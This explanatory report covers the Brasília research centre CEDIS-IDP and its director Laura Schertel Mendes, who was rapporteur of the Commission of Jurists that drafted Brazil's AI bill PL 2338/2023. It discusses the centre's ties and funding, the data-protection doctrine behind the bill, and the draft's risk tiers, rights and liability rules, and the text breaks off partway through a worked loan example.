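# CEDIS-IDP and Brazil's AI bill

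## What is CEDIS-IDP, and what does it do?

CEDIS-IDP, the Centro de Direito, Internet e Sociedade (Centre for Law, Internet and Society), is a research centre on internet law in Brasília. It is part of IDP, the Instituto Brasileiro de Ensino, Desenvolvimento e Pesquisa, a private law school that the Supreme Court justice Gilmar Mendes co-founded. The centre matters to Brazil's AI bill mostly because of its director, Laura Schertel Mendes. She was rapporteur of the Commission of Jurists, a group of legal experts the Senate appointed in 2022 to draft an AI law. The rapporteur writes the report and proposes the text. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco filed the resulting text in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023. The Senate picked individual jurists, not institutions, for the Commission. IDP described the text as the Commission's work in its news item on the filing.

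A Brazilian bill needs the approval of both houses of Congress, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies, and it starts in the house of the member who files it. The leadership of that house sends it to one or more committees. In each committee, a rapporteur studies the bill, weighs the amendments that colleagues propose and recommends a text, which may be a full rewrite (a *substitutivo*). Rapporteurs hold much of the drafting power, so access to them is useful. A Senado Federal report on the AI bill, for example, goes through numbered amendments one by one, including number 135, which proposed deleting the rules on preliminary assessment of AI systems. After the first house votes, the second repeats the process. For PL 2338/2023, the second house is the Chamber. *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro, Fernandes and Diniz, summarises a seminar that the Chamber's Special Committee on the bill held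 in Curitiba on 22 October 2025. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes but cannot write new ones. The President then has fifteen working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto by an absolute majority in each house.

### Origins and people

IDP gives no founding date on the centre's pages. IDP (2024) called Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar, one of the people who conceived the centre, and in a tribute to him IDP credited Doneda and Schertel Mendes with bringing its researchers together. The centre existed by 6 and 7 October 2015, when it held an international privacy conference, its earliest activity on record. Its co-host was the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), which Hunton & Williams (2015), the law firm that houses CIPL, described as a global think tank on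 privacy policy. Peter Hustinx, a former European Data Protection Supervisor, was one of the two opening speakers, according to the programme, CIPL and CEDIS/IDP's *Diálogo Global sobre Privacidade* (2015).

IDP says the centre's purpose is to help consolidate fundamental rights online, through means that include privacy, data protection, free expression, competition and innovation. The last two distinguish its stated aims from those of a digital rights group. IDP's *Edital para Seleção de Membros Voluntários* (2021), a call for volunteer researchers, gives the fullest statement of these aims and adds that the centre wants to be a meeting point for academics, government, companies and civil society. Its guest lists should be interpreted with this convening role in mind.

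The same 2021 call names Schertel Mendes and Doneda as joint coordinators. Doneda had worked with the jurist Stefano Rodotà at Italy's data protection authority before he taught in Brazil. He died in 2022 (IDP, *Nota de Pesar*, 2022), and Schertel Mendes has led the centre since. Profiles by IDP (*Laura Schertel Ferreira Mendes*) and Stanford HAI (*Laura Schertel Mendes*) list her as director, as does the programme of a July 2025 seminar (IDP, 2025). She may not lead alone, since IDP's early 2025 recruitment notice, *CEDIS opens selection process for researchers in artificial intelligence and data protection*, lists her and Victor Oliveira Fernandes as coordinators. Fernandes is a law professor who has also served as a commissioner of Cade, the competition authority. By April 2026, IDP (2026) was calling Schertel Mendes "IDP director", which could mean a post in the school as a whole or refer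 loosely to the centre.

Fernandes is not the only person at the centre with ties to government. Among the people attached to its research lines, IDP has listed a director of the national data protection authority (ANPD), an adviser to the presidency of the Supreme Court, an adviser to one of its justices and a legislative consultant at the Chamber of Deputies. IDP's panel at a launch debate for Cecilia Rikap's book *The Rulers*, on the power of the big cloud companies, included an ANPD director who teaches at the school and a researcher of the centre who is chief of staff to Cade's presidency. The centre therefore has very close ties to the bodies that make and apply digital law in Brazil. This is not evidence that anyone misused a post, and a law school in a capital city will always recruit from the state institutions around it.

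### Research and training

Most people join the centre through a study group. The 2021 call offered 70 unpaid places, 50 for IDP students and 20 for outsiders, in the Privacy Lab, a group that examines how courts apply the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law. Volunteers met online every second Monday for an hour and a half. They read set texts and court decisions in the first half of the year, then wrote articles on the decisions they had collected in the second. The best articles were to go into a joint book. For the 2023 round, IDP counted more than 230 applications.

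The paid staff is much smaller. The early 2025 notice offered seven research posts, each for twenty hours a week over a renewable year, to work on AI and social network regulation and on data protection case law. Stipends ran from 2,000 reais for graduates and master's students to 4,000 for the one post that required a doctorate. If those are monthly sums, as Brazilian research grants usually are, the seven posts cost 19,000 reais a month in total. On this evidence, the centre is a modest operation with a wide circle of volunteers and professors, and its reach must come more from who those people are than from its budget.

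AI has had its own unit, the Laboratório de Governança e Regulação de Inteligência Artificial (LIA), since at least January 2024. That month, IDP's *Chamada Pública para Seleção de Novos Pesquisadores(as)* (2024) advertised ten places for researchers at the lab, with three reserved for women and Black applicants. Its academic coordinators were Schertel Mendes and Tainá Aguiar Junquilho, another IDP professor. The lab's reports, as listed by IDP, include a survey of regulatory trends around the world, a technical note on deepfakes in the 2024 elections and a map of the risks of AI in Brazilian courts. IDP also lists a submission to the ANPD on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules) and a 2026 report on elections and the co-regulation of digital platforms. Judging by this list, the lab studies rules and institutions, not the inner workings of AI systems.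 IDP also runs a separate AI ethics group with Mackenzie Presbyterian University. That group, which produced the deepfake note jointly with the lab, was recruiting again in 2026 through IDP's *Edital do Processo Seletivo do Grupo de Pesquisa Ethics4AI* (2026).

The centre's more academic output includes two thematic dossiers, which are collections of articles on a single subject. One is titled "Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Epistemology", and the other covers privacy and data protection in policing and criminal procedure. Most of the other publications IDP lists are by its own professors. The list includes works on competition between digital platforms and one work by Gilmar Mendes and Fernandes.

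The centre now does a good part of its teaching through the Danilo Doneda International Chair. It launched the chair on 6 November 2024 with CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, whose members come from government, business, academia and civil society. The chair is due to bring in foreign professors every year and include a law course from CGI.br's Internet Governance School. At the launch, Benedikt Buchner of the University of Augsburg lectured on privacy, data protection and AI. The opening panel included Supreme Court justices Gilmar Mendes and Edson Fachin, along with Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice who had chaired the Commission of Jurists.

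The chair held its first summer school in Brasília from 12 to 14 May 2025, with AI first on the list of themes. IDP's call, *Cátedra Internacional Danilo Doneda Summer School 2025* (2025), set out an evening lecture for up to 200 people, a day of classes for 50 and a day for up to ten researchers to present their own work. Half of those ten slots were reserved for IDP students and graduates. The call justifies the AI theme by arguing that a few large corporations dominate the market, that their products may deepen inequality in countries where many people lack decent internet access, and that research should therefore support national solutions as well as fundamental rights. The chair returned to this concern in March 2026 with an open seminar on Brazil's dependence on foreign technology, announced in IDP's *Danilo Doneda Chair Promotes Seminar on Digital Sovereignty and Technological Regulation*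 (2026). A month later, Schertel Mendes was on the programme of a meeting on AI in the courts organised by the National Council of Justice, which oversees the judiciary.

### Partners and money

CIPL is the best-documented partner and the one that brings companies closest to the centre. The law firm and member companies finance it. Hunton & Williams (2015) reported that a CIPL delegation, including several members, went to Brasília and Rio de Janeiro in March 2015 to discuss Brazil's draft privacy law with officials and a possible workshop with potential local partners. This led to the October conference at IDP. CIPL also used the trip for other meetings, including one with Fabricio da Mota Alves, then an adviser to Senator Aloysio Nunes Ferreira, to whom CIPL later wrote about a Senate privacy bill. The circle of people who work on digital law in Brasília is small, and ten years later Mota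 Alves was listed to moderate a panel at an IDP seminar on AI.

Both partners date their cooperation "since 2015", but CIPL lists no joint events between the October 2015 conference and a workshop in September 2019, two months after the launch of a joint project on putting the LGPD into practice. Hunton Andrews Kurth, as the firm was by then called, invited law firms, private organisations and public institutions to take part. By early 2021 the partners had held 13 events and produced two white papers, and they planned seven more events and four more papers for that year. Those figures come from CIPL and CEDIS-IDP's infographic *Effective LGPD*, which describes the events as invitation-only and exclusive to project participants, who would get a chance to "engage with top global market leaders in data privacy".

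The infographic mentions no fee or sponsor, so it does not show whether the centre earned anything from the arrangement. It does show that companies could join closed discussions, held under the centre's name, about how a new law should work, and that the project was meant to involve the authority that would enforce that law. It is indirect evidence about the AI bill, because the project was about data protection, with AI as one of its listed topics, and took place before the Senate appointed the Commission of Jurists.

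On AI, the centre has a technical chamber on innovation with FIESP, the São Paulo state industry federation, according to IDP's *Projetos CEDIS*. It also works with public and international bodies. For the 2025 summer school, NIC.br, which runs the .br domain and carries out CGI.br's decisions, offered up to four domestic flights, and IDP offered lodging for up to four researchers. The UN Development Programme supported the centre's work on court decisions, and UNESCO joined it for a panel on transparency in AI. The centre has industry ties, but its partner list is not that of an industry front.

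### IDP and Gilmar Mendes

IDP, the school behind the centre, attracts far more controversy than the centre does. The Rio Times, a small English-language outlet, says IDP was founded in 1998, has about 1,500 students and is a business that also earns money from events and from contracts with government and companies. In the outlet's view, no other sitting justice has a stake in a private commercial institution comparable to Gilmar Mendes's stake in IDP. IDP presents Mendes as one of its professors, while the University of Münster's *Justice Gilmar Mendes and the IDP Academic Law Coordinator visit DWIH* describes him simply as its founder. Brazilian law lets a judge teach and hold shares in a company but not run one.

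Laura Schertel Mendes is his daughter. Her qualifications do not depend on him or on IDP. She has a doctorate from the Humboldt University in Berlin and a chair at the public University of Brasília. But when he opens an event at the centre or praises its work as a Supreme Court justice, that is not outside endorsement, because he founded the school and his daughter directs the centre.

Most of the recent criticism is about the Lisbon Forum, a yearly conference that IDP organises with the Fundação Getulio Vargas, another Brazilian university, and the University of Lisbon. The Brazilian press calls it "Gilmarpalooza", after the music festival Lollapalooza. University of Münster's *Forum de Lisboa* (2026), an account by a German law professor's department, soberly describes the June 2026 edition, which had around 500 participants, dealt mainly with constitutional law and included a useful panel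 on AI in Brazilian courts. *Gilmar Mendes estabelece novo padrão de influência política e empresarial no STF* (Vilela, 2026), published in the *Gazeta do Povo*, a conservative newspaper that is often hostile to the Supreme Court, argued that the justice had used IDP and its events to make dealings between the court, business and politicians look normal. Mendes had already responded to such charges in June. *Gilmar desafia críticos e propõe edição mundial do "Gilmarpalooza"* (Abrão, 2026) reported that he closed the forum with ironic remarks about its critics, defended its international importance and proposed a world edition. He did not address the complaint about access. In November, *GilmarPalooza leva ministros e parlamentares a Buenos Aires* (Rechmann, 2026) reported on an edition in Argentina for judges of the two highest courts, business people and politicians, among them Hugo Motta,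 the president of the Chamber of Deputies.

Those articles raise concerns about judges who mix with people who may have cases before them. With an AI bill, the concern is instead about access to legislators. On 31 July 2025, IDP hosted a free seminar on AI regulation on its campus, with the centre's support. Gilmar Mendes was to open it. Schertel Mendes was to moderate the first panel, and the confirmed speakers included Pacheco (who had filed the bill), Eduardo Gomes (its rapporteur in the Senate) and Aguinaldo Ribeiro (its rapporteur in the Chamber, where the text could still be changed). Few research centres could assemble such a panel. However, the event was public, with open registration, and the second panel included both the legal director of the banking federation Febraban and Bruno Bioni, an IDP professor who founded the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil.

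## What legal ideas did its scholars bring to AI?

Schertel Mendes's work on AI builds on informational self-determination, the idea from German constitutional law that people should, in principle, decide who may use data about them and for what. She and Doneda argued for years that Brazil should recognise such a right, and the AI bill's chapter on rights is easier to follow with that argument in mind.

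### From a German census to the Brazilian Constitution

In 1983 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed a full census of West Germany but struck down rules in the census law that let authorities use the answers for other purposes, such as correcting local registers of residents. It relied on the general right of personality, which German judges derive from human dignity and the freedom to develop one's personality. The court argued that people who don't know what the state has on file about them may stop going to protests or joining associations, and that no personal data are too trivial to protect because computers can combine any record with any other. The state can still override the right for an important public interest, but only under a clear statute that fixes the purpose, limits the data to what is necessary and includes safeguards.

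Brazil's 1988 Constitution had no such right. It protected private life and the secrecy of communications, and it created *habeas data*, a court action that lets people see and correct records about themselves in public databases. Rodrigo Brandão's chapter in *Digital Constitutionalism* (Spiecker gen. Döhmann, Schertel Mendes and Campos, 2025) recounts how the Supreme Court read these clauses narrowly. In 2006 the court held that the Constitution protected data in transit, not data in storage. In 2012 Gilmar Mendes, as rapporteur, applied this distinction to a case in which police officers had read the call records on seized phones, and described a phone number as a mere combination of digits. Drawing on Doneda's book *Da privacidade à proteção de dados pessoais* ("From Privacy to the Protection of Personal Data"), Brandão argues that the problem was that the courts asked only whether information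 was secret, and secrecy depended on whether it was intimate.

Schertel Mendes argued from the Constitution's text that if people can go to court to see and correct their data, there must be a right that this action serves. She gave a version of this argument in her June 2019 article *Proteção de dados pessoais*, which identified that right with informational self-determination and grounded it in private life and human dignity. She was then a professor at the University of Brasília and IDP. The article updated her 2014 book, whose subtitle already referred to a new fundamental right.

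By then Brazil had the LGPD, which Congress passed in 2018 to replace separate rules for different sectors. Schertel Mendes and Doneda were among the academics who had called for a general law, in a 2016 work they wrote together. Schertel Mendes also credited the start of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data with helping to bring the law about. In her account, the LGPD works in three stages. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract. They must then respect people's rights to see, correct and delete their data, and keep the data secure. If they fail, they owe compensation and face sanctions, including fines of up to 2% of their revenue in Brazil.

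Schertel Mendes also wrote in that article that older data protection laws relied on individual control, while newer ones also put duties on the companies and agencies that handle data, because they are better placed to prevent harm. Her later case for AI rules has the same two parts. She also warned that the LGPD could not protect people from later statutes, and that only a constitutional right could. Her example was a law that allowed the use of racial data in an algorithm for finding tax debtors.

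The Supreme Court recognised a separate right to data protection in 2020. During the pandemic, the federal government issued Provisional Measure 954, which ordered phone companies to give the statistics agency IBGE the names, numbers and addresses of all their customers for household surveys by phone. Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure, and on 7 May a majority of the court backed her. The government had not shown why IBGE needed so much data or how it would keep them safe, and the LGPD was not yet in force. The case closely resembled the one in 1983, since both governments had a legitimate statistical purpose but set too few limits on the data. Justice Luiz Fux derived autonomous rights to data protection and informational self-determination from private life, dignity and *habeas data*, much as Schertel Mendes had done eleven months earlier. Gilmar Mendes also voted for a separate right,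 eight years after his opinion on the phone records.

Brandão considers the academic writing, including hers, crucial to this change. He says so in a book she co-edited, and also names other scholars, some of whom had made the case by 2011. Her work was clearly part of the argument that won, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the result.

Constitutional Amendment 115, which Congress approved on 10 February 2022, added personal data protection to the Constitution's list of fundamental rights and gave the federal government sole power to legislate on it. As an academic, Schertel Mendes had called for this safeguard against later statutes. In June 2022 she was on a panel about the new right at the National Council of Justice with Villas Bôas Cueva, the chair of the Commission of Jurists. The programme (CNJ, 2022) lists her as a professor and as rapporteur of a commission on a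 data protection law for criminal justice, an area that the LGPD largely leaves out. She was also a rapporteur for the AI draft.

### How the centre studied the LGPD

While its professors argued over doctrine, the centre itself mostly worked on how to apply the new law. IDP says "LGPD Efetiva 2021", that year's round of the project with CIPL, aimed to consolidate interpretations of the law, learn from other countries and develop good data governance in private organisations. The project's page still lists the four white papers and seven events as plans, so it does not show whether they were completed. The centre did take a policy position as an institution in a report with CIPL on the role of the ANPD, which IDP lists among its publications. In it, the partners urged the government to set up the authority immediately and analysed what it should do first.

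Its larger project is the panel "LGPD nos Tribunais" ("The LGPD in the Courts"). Schertel Mendes, Doneda and the labour judge Bráulio Gusmão devised it, and the Privacy Lab began work on it in 2021 as part of a research line on data protection and fundamental rights, according to CEDIS-IDP's *CEDIS publica edital de seleção para o Projeto IDP Privacy Lab* (2021). The legal database company Jusbrasil supplies the court decisions, and the UN Development Programme supports the work. About 50 researchers analysed 274 decisions for the first edition.

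The fifth edition, *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026), covers decisions published between 2 October 2024 and 1 October 2025. Jusbrasil searched official gazettes and court websites for four terms, including "LGPD" and the law's number, and found 24,634 documents. The previous edition had 15,921, and the first had 584, according to the news site Por Dentro de Minas. Jusbrasil's AI models then graded each document from 1, for a passing mention of data protection, to 4, for a case whose outcome depended on the LGPD. The team kept the 5,555 documents that had a grade of 3 or 4, cited a specific provision of the law and were full judgments by a trial judge or an appeal panel.

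Eighteen volunteers checked the models' work on a random sample of 300 decisions and found an average accuracy of about 94%, which is good enough for broad trends but less so for small categories. The percentages also describe only cases in which data protection mattered.

Liability for harm was the most common subject, with 2,179 decisions, or 39%. Many of these cases involve fraudsters who used leaked data to send convincing fake bills or take out contracts in someone else's name. Silva and colleagues noted that judges often find a company's security inadequate without saying what the company should have done.

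Brazil's judges accept the right to informational self-determination but disagree about whether a violation alone entitles someone to compensation. In 2023 a panel of the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, held that people whose ordinary data had leaked must prove concrete harm. In August 2025 another of its panels presumed harm, because improperly disclosing data in itself violated informational self-determination. In November a third panel again required proof.

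Schertel Mendes also does data protection research outside the centre. She was general coordinator of the University of Brasília's LGPD observatory (Observatório da LGPD/UnB), which compared the LGPD with the GDPR in its *Anuário do Observatório da LGPD da Universidade de Brasília* (2023). At least three people credited there have also worked on the centre's Privacy Lab or its panel, but the observatory's work is separate from the centre's.

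### Algorithmic discrimination

Schertel Mendes's main early paper on AI, *Discriminação Algorítmica* (2019, with Mattiuzzo), examines when it is wrong to judge a person by statistics about a group. It starts from the work of the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who pointed out that law does this all the time. For example, a minimum voting age excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would vote responsibly. Using group averages is therefore not always discriminatory, but it can be unfair even when the statistics are accurate. Schertel Mendes and Mattiuzzo apply the term "algorithmic discrimination" both to false generalisations and to some accurate ones that treat a person only as a member of a group.

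They distinguish four types:

- **Statistical error:** the data are wrong, or the code handles them badly.
- **Generalisation:** the model is sound, but it misjudges someone who is unlike their group. A well-paid person in a poor neighbourhood, for instance, may be refused a loan if the lender's model knows only their address.
- **Use of sensitive information:** the result may be accurate, but it relies on legally protected data or a stand-in for them. Brazilian law forbids the use of religion in credit scores, for example.
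- **Limits on the exercise of rights:** the information used is so closely tied to a right that using it makes the right much harder to exercise. A credit score that fell whenever someone sued a bank would probably qualify.

For sensitive information, the authors add a further test. The practice is unacceptable only if it singles out a historically disadvantaged group or uses a trait that the discrimination itself helps to produce. For example, if employers avoid hiring women because they expect them to leave for their families, fewer women build careers, and the expectation seems to come true. Higher car insurance prices for young men don't cause more accidents, so they may be acceptable under this test even though they are based partly on sex.

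The typology is useful because each type needs a different remedy. Correcting the data helps with statistical error, but it doesn't help the person in the poor neighbourhood, whose address was already correct. The last type is the least precise because it depends on whether a practice affects a right too much, and the definition gives a judge no threshold.

### The limits of article 20

Article 20 is the part of the LGPD that comes closest to regulating AI. As the legal scholars Silva and Cruz set out, its main clause gives people a right to have an automated decision reviewed, and its first paragraph gives them a right to an explanation. But the article has clear gaps. As Schertel Mendes noted in 2019, it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank whose employee signs off on every credit score could argue that it doesn't apply. A presidential veto also removed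 the duty to have a human carry out the review, a change Sardinha (2022) analysed in *Direito à informação e à revisão de decisões informatizadas*. A company can therefore respond to a complaint about one algorithm's decision by having another algorithm review it.

The centre's panel shows that people often use the article anyway. Of the 5,555 decisions in the latest edition, 2,107 dealt with the rights of people whose data were at stake, and these explicitly cited article 20 more often than any other provision. Many claimants were drivers and couriers whose accounts an app had blocked. In one driver's case, the Superior Court of Justice held that a platform may suspend an account without notice when there is a risk to the platform or its users, but must then give its reasons and let the driver contest the decision.

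In their 2026 preface to the report, its scientific coordinators, Schertel Mendes and Mônica Fujimoto, wrote that courts still disagree despite that ruling. Some judges treat blocking a driver's account without a defence or human review as unlawful, restore the account and award damages. Others award damages only to drivers who can prove that they first asked for a review. This disagreement is good evidence that article 20 needs clearer wording, although a new AI law may not be the only way to provide it.

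### Joining risk and rights

European AI rules are mainly risk-based, so the more harm a system could do, the more its makers and users must do to prevent it. Schertel Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, argued that Brazil should keep this structure and add rights that people can enforce themselves, in court or before an authority. They called the result "informational due process", meaning that anyone seriously affected by an automated decision should be able to contest it and get a human involved. They based the case partly on inequality, writing that 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition in 2019 were Black.

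The two approaches also offset each other's weaknesses. Rights let a rejected applicant challenge a decision in court, which a risk assessment does not. The assessment can find patterns across thousands of decisions that a single applicant can't see. CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, describes the bill as a merger of the European risk model with a Brazilian tradition of regulating through individual and collective rights.

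Schertel Mendes and Beatriz Kira developed the argument in a chapter of the 2025 volume edited by Spiecker gen. Döhmann and colleagues. They say that Brazil learned from Europe but made its own choices, and that the bill is not a case of the "Brussels effect", in which the size of the EU market spreads its rules abroad. The bill's chapter on rights supports them, as does its plan to combine sector regulators, who know their markets, with a central coordinator that has more experience of fundamental rights. But Schertel Mendes had helped to write the bill she was assessing, and she and Kira acknowledge how much it shares with the EU's AI Act.

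There are serious arguments against adding rights. Data protection law assumes that someone holds data on an identifiable person and may decide something about them, and many AI systems don't fit that assumption. Software that detects disease in soya plants needs no personal data, and a chatbot can write text for millions of people without deciding anything about them. Explanations are also hard to give when the developers themselves can't say why a large model produced an output. And if the rights apply to every system, a small firm with a harmless product has to prepare notices and handle complaints, a burden that risk-based rules are meant to avoid.

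These worries mattered politically. A Professor Curzi told CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, that technology companies and industry associations, especially those linked to agribusiness, had lobbied over the bill's due process rules, although the same account misdescribes the bill's path through Congress. In December 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a text without the chapters on rights and governance. Schertel Mendes and Kira called it a setback and pointed out that it also dropped algorithmic impact assessments, without which a risk-based law has little basis. That is a strong objection to Pontes's text, but it doesn't show that the rights themselves are workable.

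The 2025 chapter examines the April 2024 version of the bill, which gives everyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, along with rights to data protection and freedom from discrimination. The rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human supervision apply only to high-risk systems, so people affected by the soya software would have a right to an explanation only if it counted as high-risk. Schertel Mendes and Kira add that many of these rights already exist in the LGPD, including the review of automated decisions under article 20, so companies that comply with that law have less new work to do.

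This deals well with the burden on low-risk uses. It is less convincing on whether the rights fit, because the overlap with the LGPD helps only where a system uses personal data. In 2023 the two scholars hoped that a new version would add rules for generative AI and specify how people could exercise their rights. The risk half of the model also has difficulties, which Frazão, another member of the Commission of Jurists, explored in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2024).

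In their 2023 article, Schertel Mendes and Kira tied the stronger rights to a system's effect on the person, such as a significant impact or a legal consequence. In the text they defended in 2025, those rights depend instead on the system's risk class, which the supplier assesses first. Regulators can correct that assessment, but until they do, someone harmed by a system wrongly rated as low-risk may have no right to an explanation under the bill and would have to rely on article 20.

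## How did the Commission of Jurists write the draft?

In early 2022 the Senate wanted a single text to replace three of its pending AI bills, all short. Senator Styvenson Valentim's PL 5051/2019 had seven articles. It treated AI systems as aids to human decisions and made whoever supervised a system liable for the harm it caused. PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, had six articles. PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was furthest along because the Chamber had already passed it. According to the summary in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), the bill's ten articles defined AI, listed aims and principles, and left regulation to the bodies responsible for each sector.

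Bismarck himself described his bill as one of principles at the Commission's first meeting, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He had chosen not to try to foresee every use of AI, because he wanted a law that would help Brazil produce patents and university research. That is a reasonable aim for a young technology, but the bill left little to enforce.

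Experts at the Commission's hearings complained about this. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes of Data Privacy Brasil pointed out that none of the three bills set a procedure for assessing risk. Civil liability specialists objected that PL 21/2020 made companies liable mainly when they were at fault. Schertel Mendes summed up the hearings in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), saying that principles can guide judges well but are not always as useful to developers, so the law also needed concrete duties and procedures.

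### From the first meeting to the bill

Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the Commission through Act 4 of 17 February 2022. Its 18 members had 120 days to draft a substitute text for the three bills, and in July they got another 120. At its first formal meeting, on 30 March, the Commission approved a plan to hear the public, then study foreign experience, and then write the text.

The Commission held public hearings on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May. About 60 guests spoke on 12 panels, for more than 20 hours in total. The Commission also received 102 written submissions, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), and held an international seminar on 9 and 10 June.

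The programme, Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas*, listed academics and speakers from digital rights groups, Google, Meta and the national confederation of industry. It gave an IDP affiliation for only two speakers, Bianca Kremer and Tainá Aguiar Junquilho. Junquilho was later a coordinator of the centre's AI lab.

Some industry speakers wanted a law. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo spoke for P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers, in the hearing transcribed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He asked for duties and liability to depend on a system's purpose, and repeated another speaker's example that a driverless vehicle sowing seeds on a farm is much less dangerous than a driverless car in a street. He also wanted regulatory sandboxes, clear penalties and rules on how a central body would work with the sector regulators. Most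 of this ended up in the draft, which classed autonomous vehicles as high-risk only where they could endanger people.

After the hearings, the Commission split into five subgroups, each of which proposed chapters of the law. The subgroups covered concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk and impact assessment, innovation, and supervision. The members approved the final report on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and delivered it to the Senate on 6 December. The report was more than 900 pages long and included a draft law of just over 40 articles, which had no separate chapter on generative AI.

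The Commission's task was to replace the three old bills, but in May 2023 Pacheco filed its text as a new bill, PL 2338/2023. Senado Federal describes the 45-article bill as based largely on the Commission's draft.

### Who wrote it

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the chair, ran the meetings and put the work plan and the final report to the vote. Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur, ran the drafting. She presented the work plan, summarised the hearings, coordinated the subgroups and explained the finished text to the other members. She insisted at the December vote that the report was a collective work and that nobody had dissented, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022).

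The transcripts do not make clear how much of the wording was hers. On 6 December, Villas Bôas Cueva remarked that members had argued intensely in their internal meetings but said very little in public. When he opened the final report for discussion, nobody spoke before the vote.

However, several of the other members' requests from the first meeting reappear in the draft. Filipe Medon opposed a single liability rule for all AI, and the draft has two. Clara Iglesias Keller wanted people to be able to contest a system's use. Mariana Valente asked for extra requirements on the state and for clearer permission to mine copyrighted databases for research. This supports Schertel Mendes's description of a shared text, although a rapporteur who combines five sets of chapters still has a lot of influence over the result.

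At least two of the 18 members, Schertel Mendes and Danilo Doneda, had direct ties to the centre. IDP names Doneda as a former director. Miriam Wimmer is very probably a third, because the centre's list of researchers includes a director of the ANPD with a doctorate in communication policy, a description that fits her. Keller's membership of the centre is unconfirmed. Bruno Bioni was teaching at IDP by 2025, but that ties him to the school rather than the centre.

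The likely count is therefore three out of 18. These three held a larger share of the drafting posts, with Schertel Mendes as rapporteur and Doneda and Wimmer coordinating two of the five subgroups. Keller, Bioni and Valente coordinated the others. Doneda missed the vote on 1 December because of illness and died before the Commission delivered the report on 6 December.

The members also had ties to other institutions. Bioni was affiliated with Data Privacy Brasil, Villas Bôas Cueva with the Superior Court of Justice and Wimmer with the ANPD. Frederico Quadros D'Almeida and Victor Marcel Pinheiro worked for the Senate. Fabrício da Mota Alves and Doneda represented Congress on the national data protection council.

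### What the draft required

The draft puts duties on people and organisations that supply or operate AI systems. A supplier develops a system, or has one developed, to sell it or use it in a service under its own name. An operator uses a system for its own benefit, unless that use is private and non-professional. The Commission avoided calling operators "users" because Brazilians would take that word to mean consumers.

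Before a system goes on the market, its supplier carries out a preliminary assessment to find its risk class. Schertel Mendes described this as simple, because the supplier only has to check the system's purpose against a list in the law. A public authority would keep that list up to date.

The draft bans three kinds of system as an excessive risk:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to make people behave in ways that harm their health or safety;
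- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or disabled people, to the same effect;
- systems that public bodies use to give people a general score for their social behaviour or personality.

The high-risk list is much longer and covers critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, essential services, credit assessment, the courts, medical diagnosis, biometric identification, criminal investigation, border control and the more dangerous autonomous vehicles. Campos Thomaz's *Memorando Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's guide to the bill, also mentions systems that assess how likely an individual is to commit a crime.

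Anyone affected by an AI system has six rights under the draft, whatever the system's risk class. They can:

1. know in advance that they are dealing with AI;
2. get an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction;
3. contest results that have legal effects or a significant impact on them;
4. have a human take part in the decision, as far as the context and the state of the technology allow;
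5. be free from discrimination and have discriminatory bias corrected;
6. have their privacy and personal data protected.

People could enforce these rights before an authority or in court, alone or as a group. The later text that Schertel Mendes and Kira defended in 2025 limited some of them to high-risk systems. Article 2 of the bill as filed also lists informational self-determination, the doctrine Schertel Mendes had long argued for, among the law's foundations.

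Suppliers and operators also have governance duties. A few, mostly about transparency, apply to every system. For high-risk systems, they must keep documentation and automatic logs, test reliability, manage data to reduce discriminatory bias, form an inclusive development team and make results explainable. They must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a fuller study of the system's risks and how to reduce them. Public bodies have further duties, such as consulting the public before using a high-risk system and publishing their assessments.

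If a system causes harm, the supplier or operator responsible must pay full compensation, however autonomous the system is. For high-risk and banned systems, liability is strict, so the victim doesn't have to prove fault, and each company is liable for its share of the harm. For all other systems, the draft presumes fault, and the company has to prove it was not at fault. The stricter rules of the Consumer Defence Code continue to apply to consumers.

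The government would choose the supervisory authority, which would receive impact assessments and reports of serious incidents, approve sandboxes and punish violations. The bill as filed capped fines at 50 million reais per violation and, for companies, at 2% of their revenue in Brazil, the same percentage as in the LGPD. Leaving the choice to the government avoided a fight over which body to pick, but it also meant nobody could judge whether the supervisor would have enough staff or independence.

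The Commission left some subjects out on purpose. Juliano Maranhão, another member, explained that it had concentrated on relations between suppliers, operators and the people their systems affect, and that jobs, the environment and public investment in AI would need other policies.

### Example: a refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of an automated score that it buys from a scoring company. The scoring company is the supplier and the bank is the operator.

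Before it sells the system, the scoring company must do a preliminary assessment, which will almost certainly classify the system as high-risk because credit assessment is on the high-risk list. The company must then document and test the system, check its data for discriminatory bias and make sure that someone can explain its scores. It must also do an impact assessment and send it to the authority.

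Before the woman applies, the bank must tell her that the process is automated, what the system predicts, how that could affect her, which categories of personal data the system uses and what part humans play. The bank must also keep the records required of an operator of a high-risk system.

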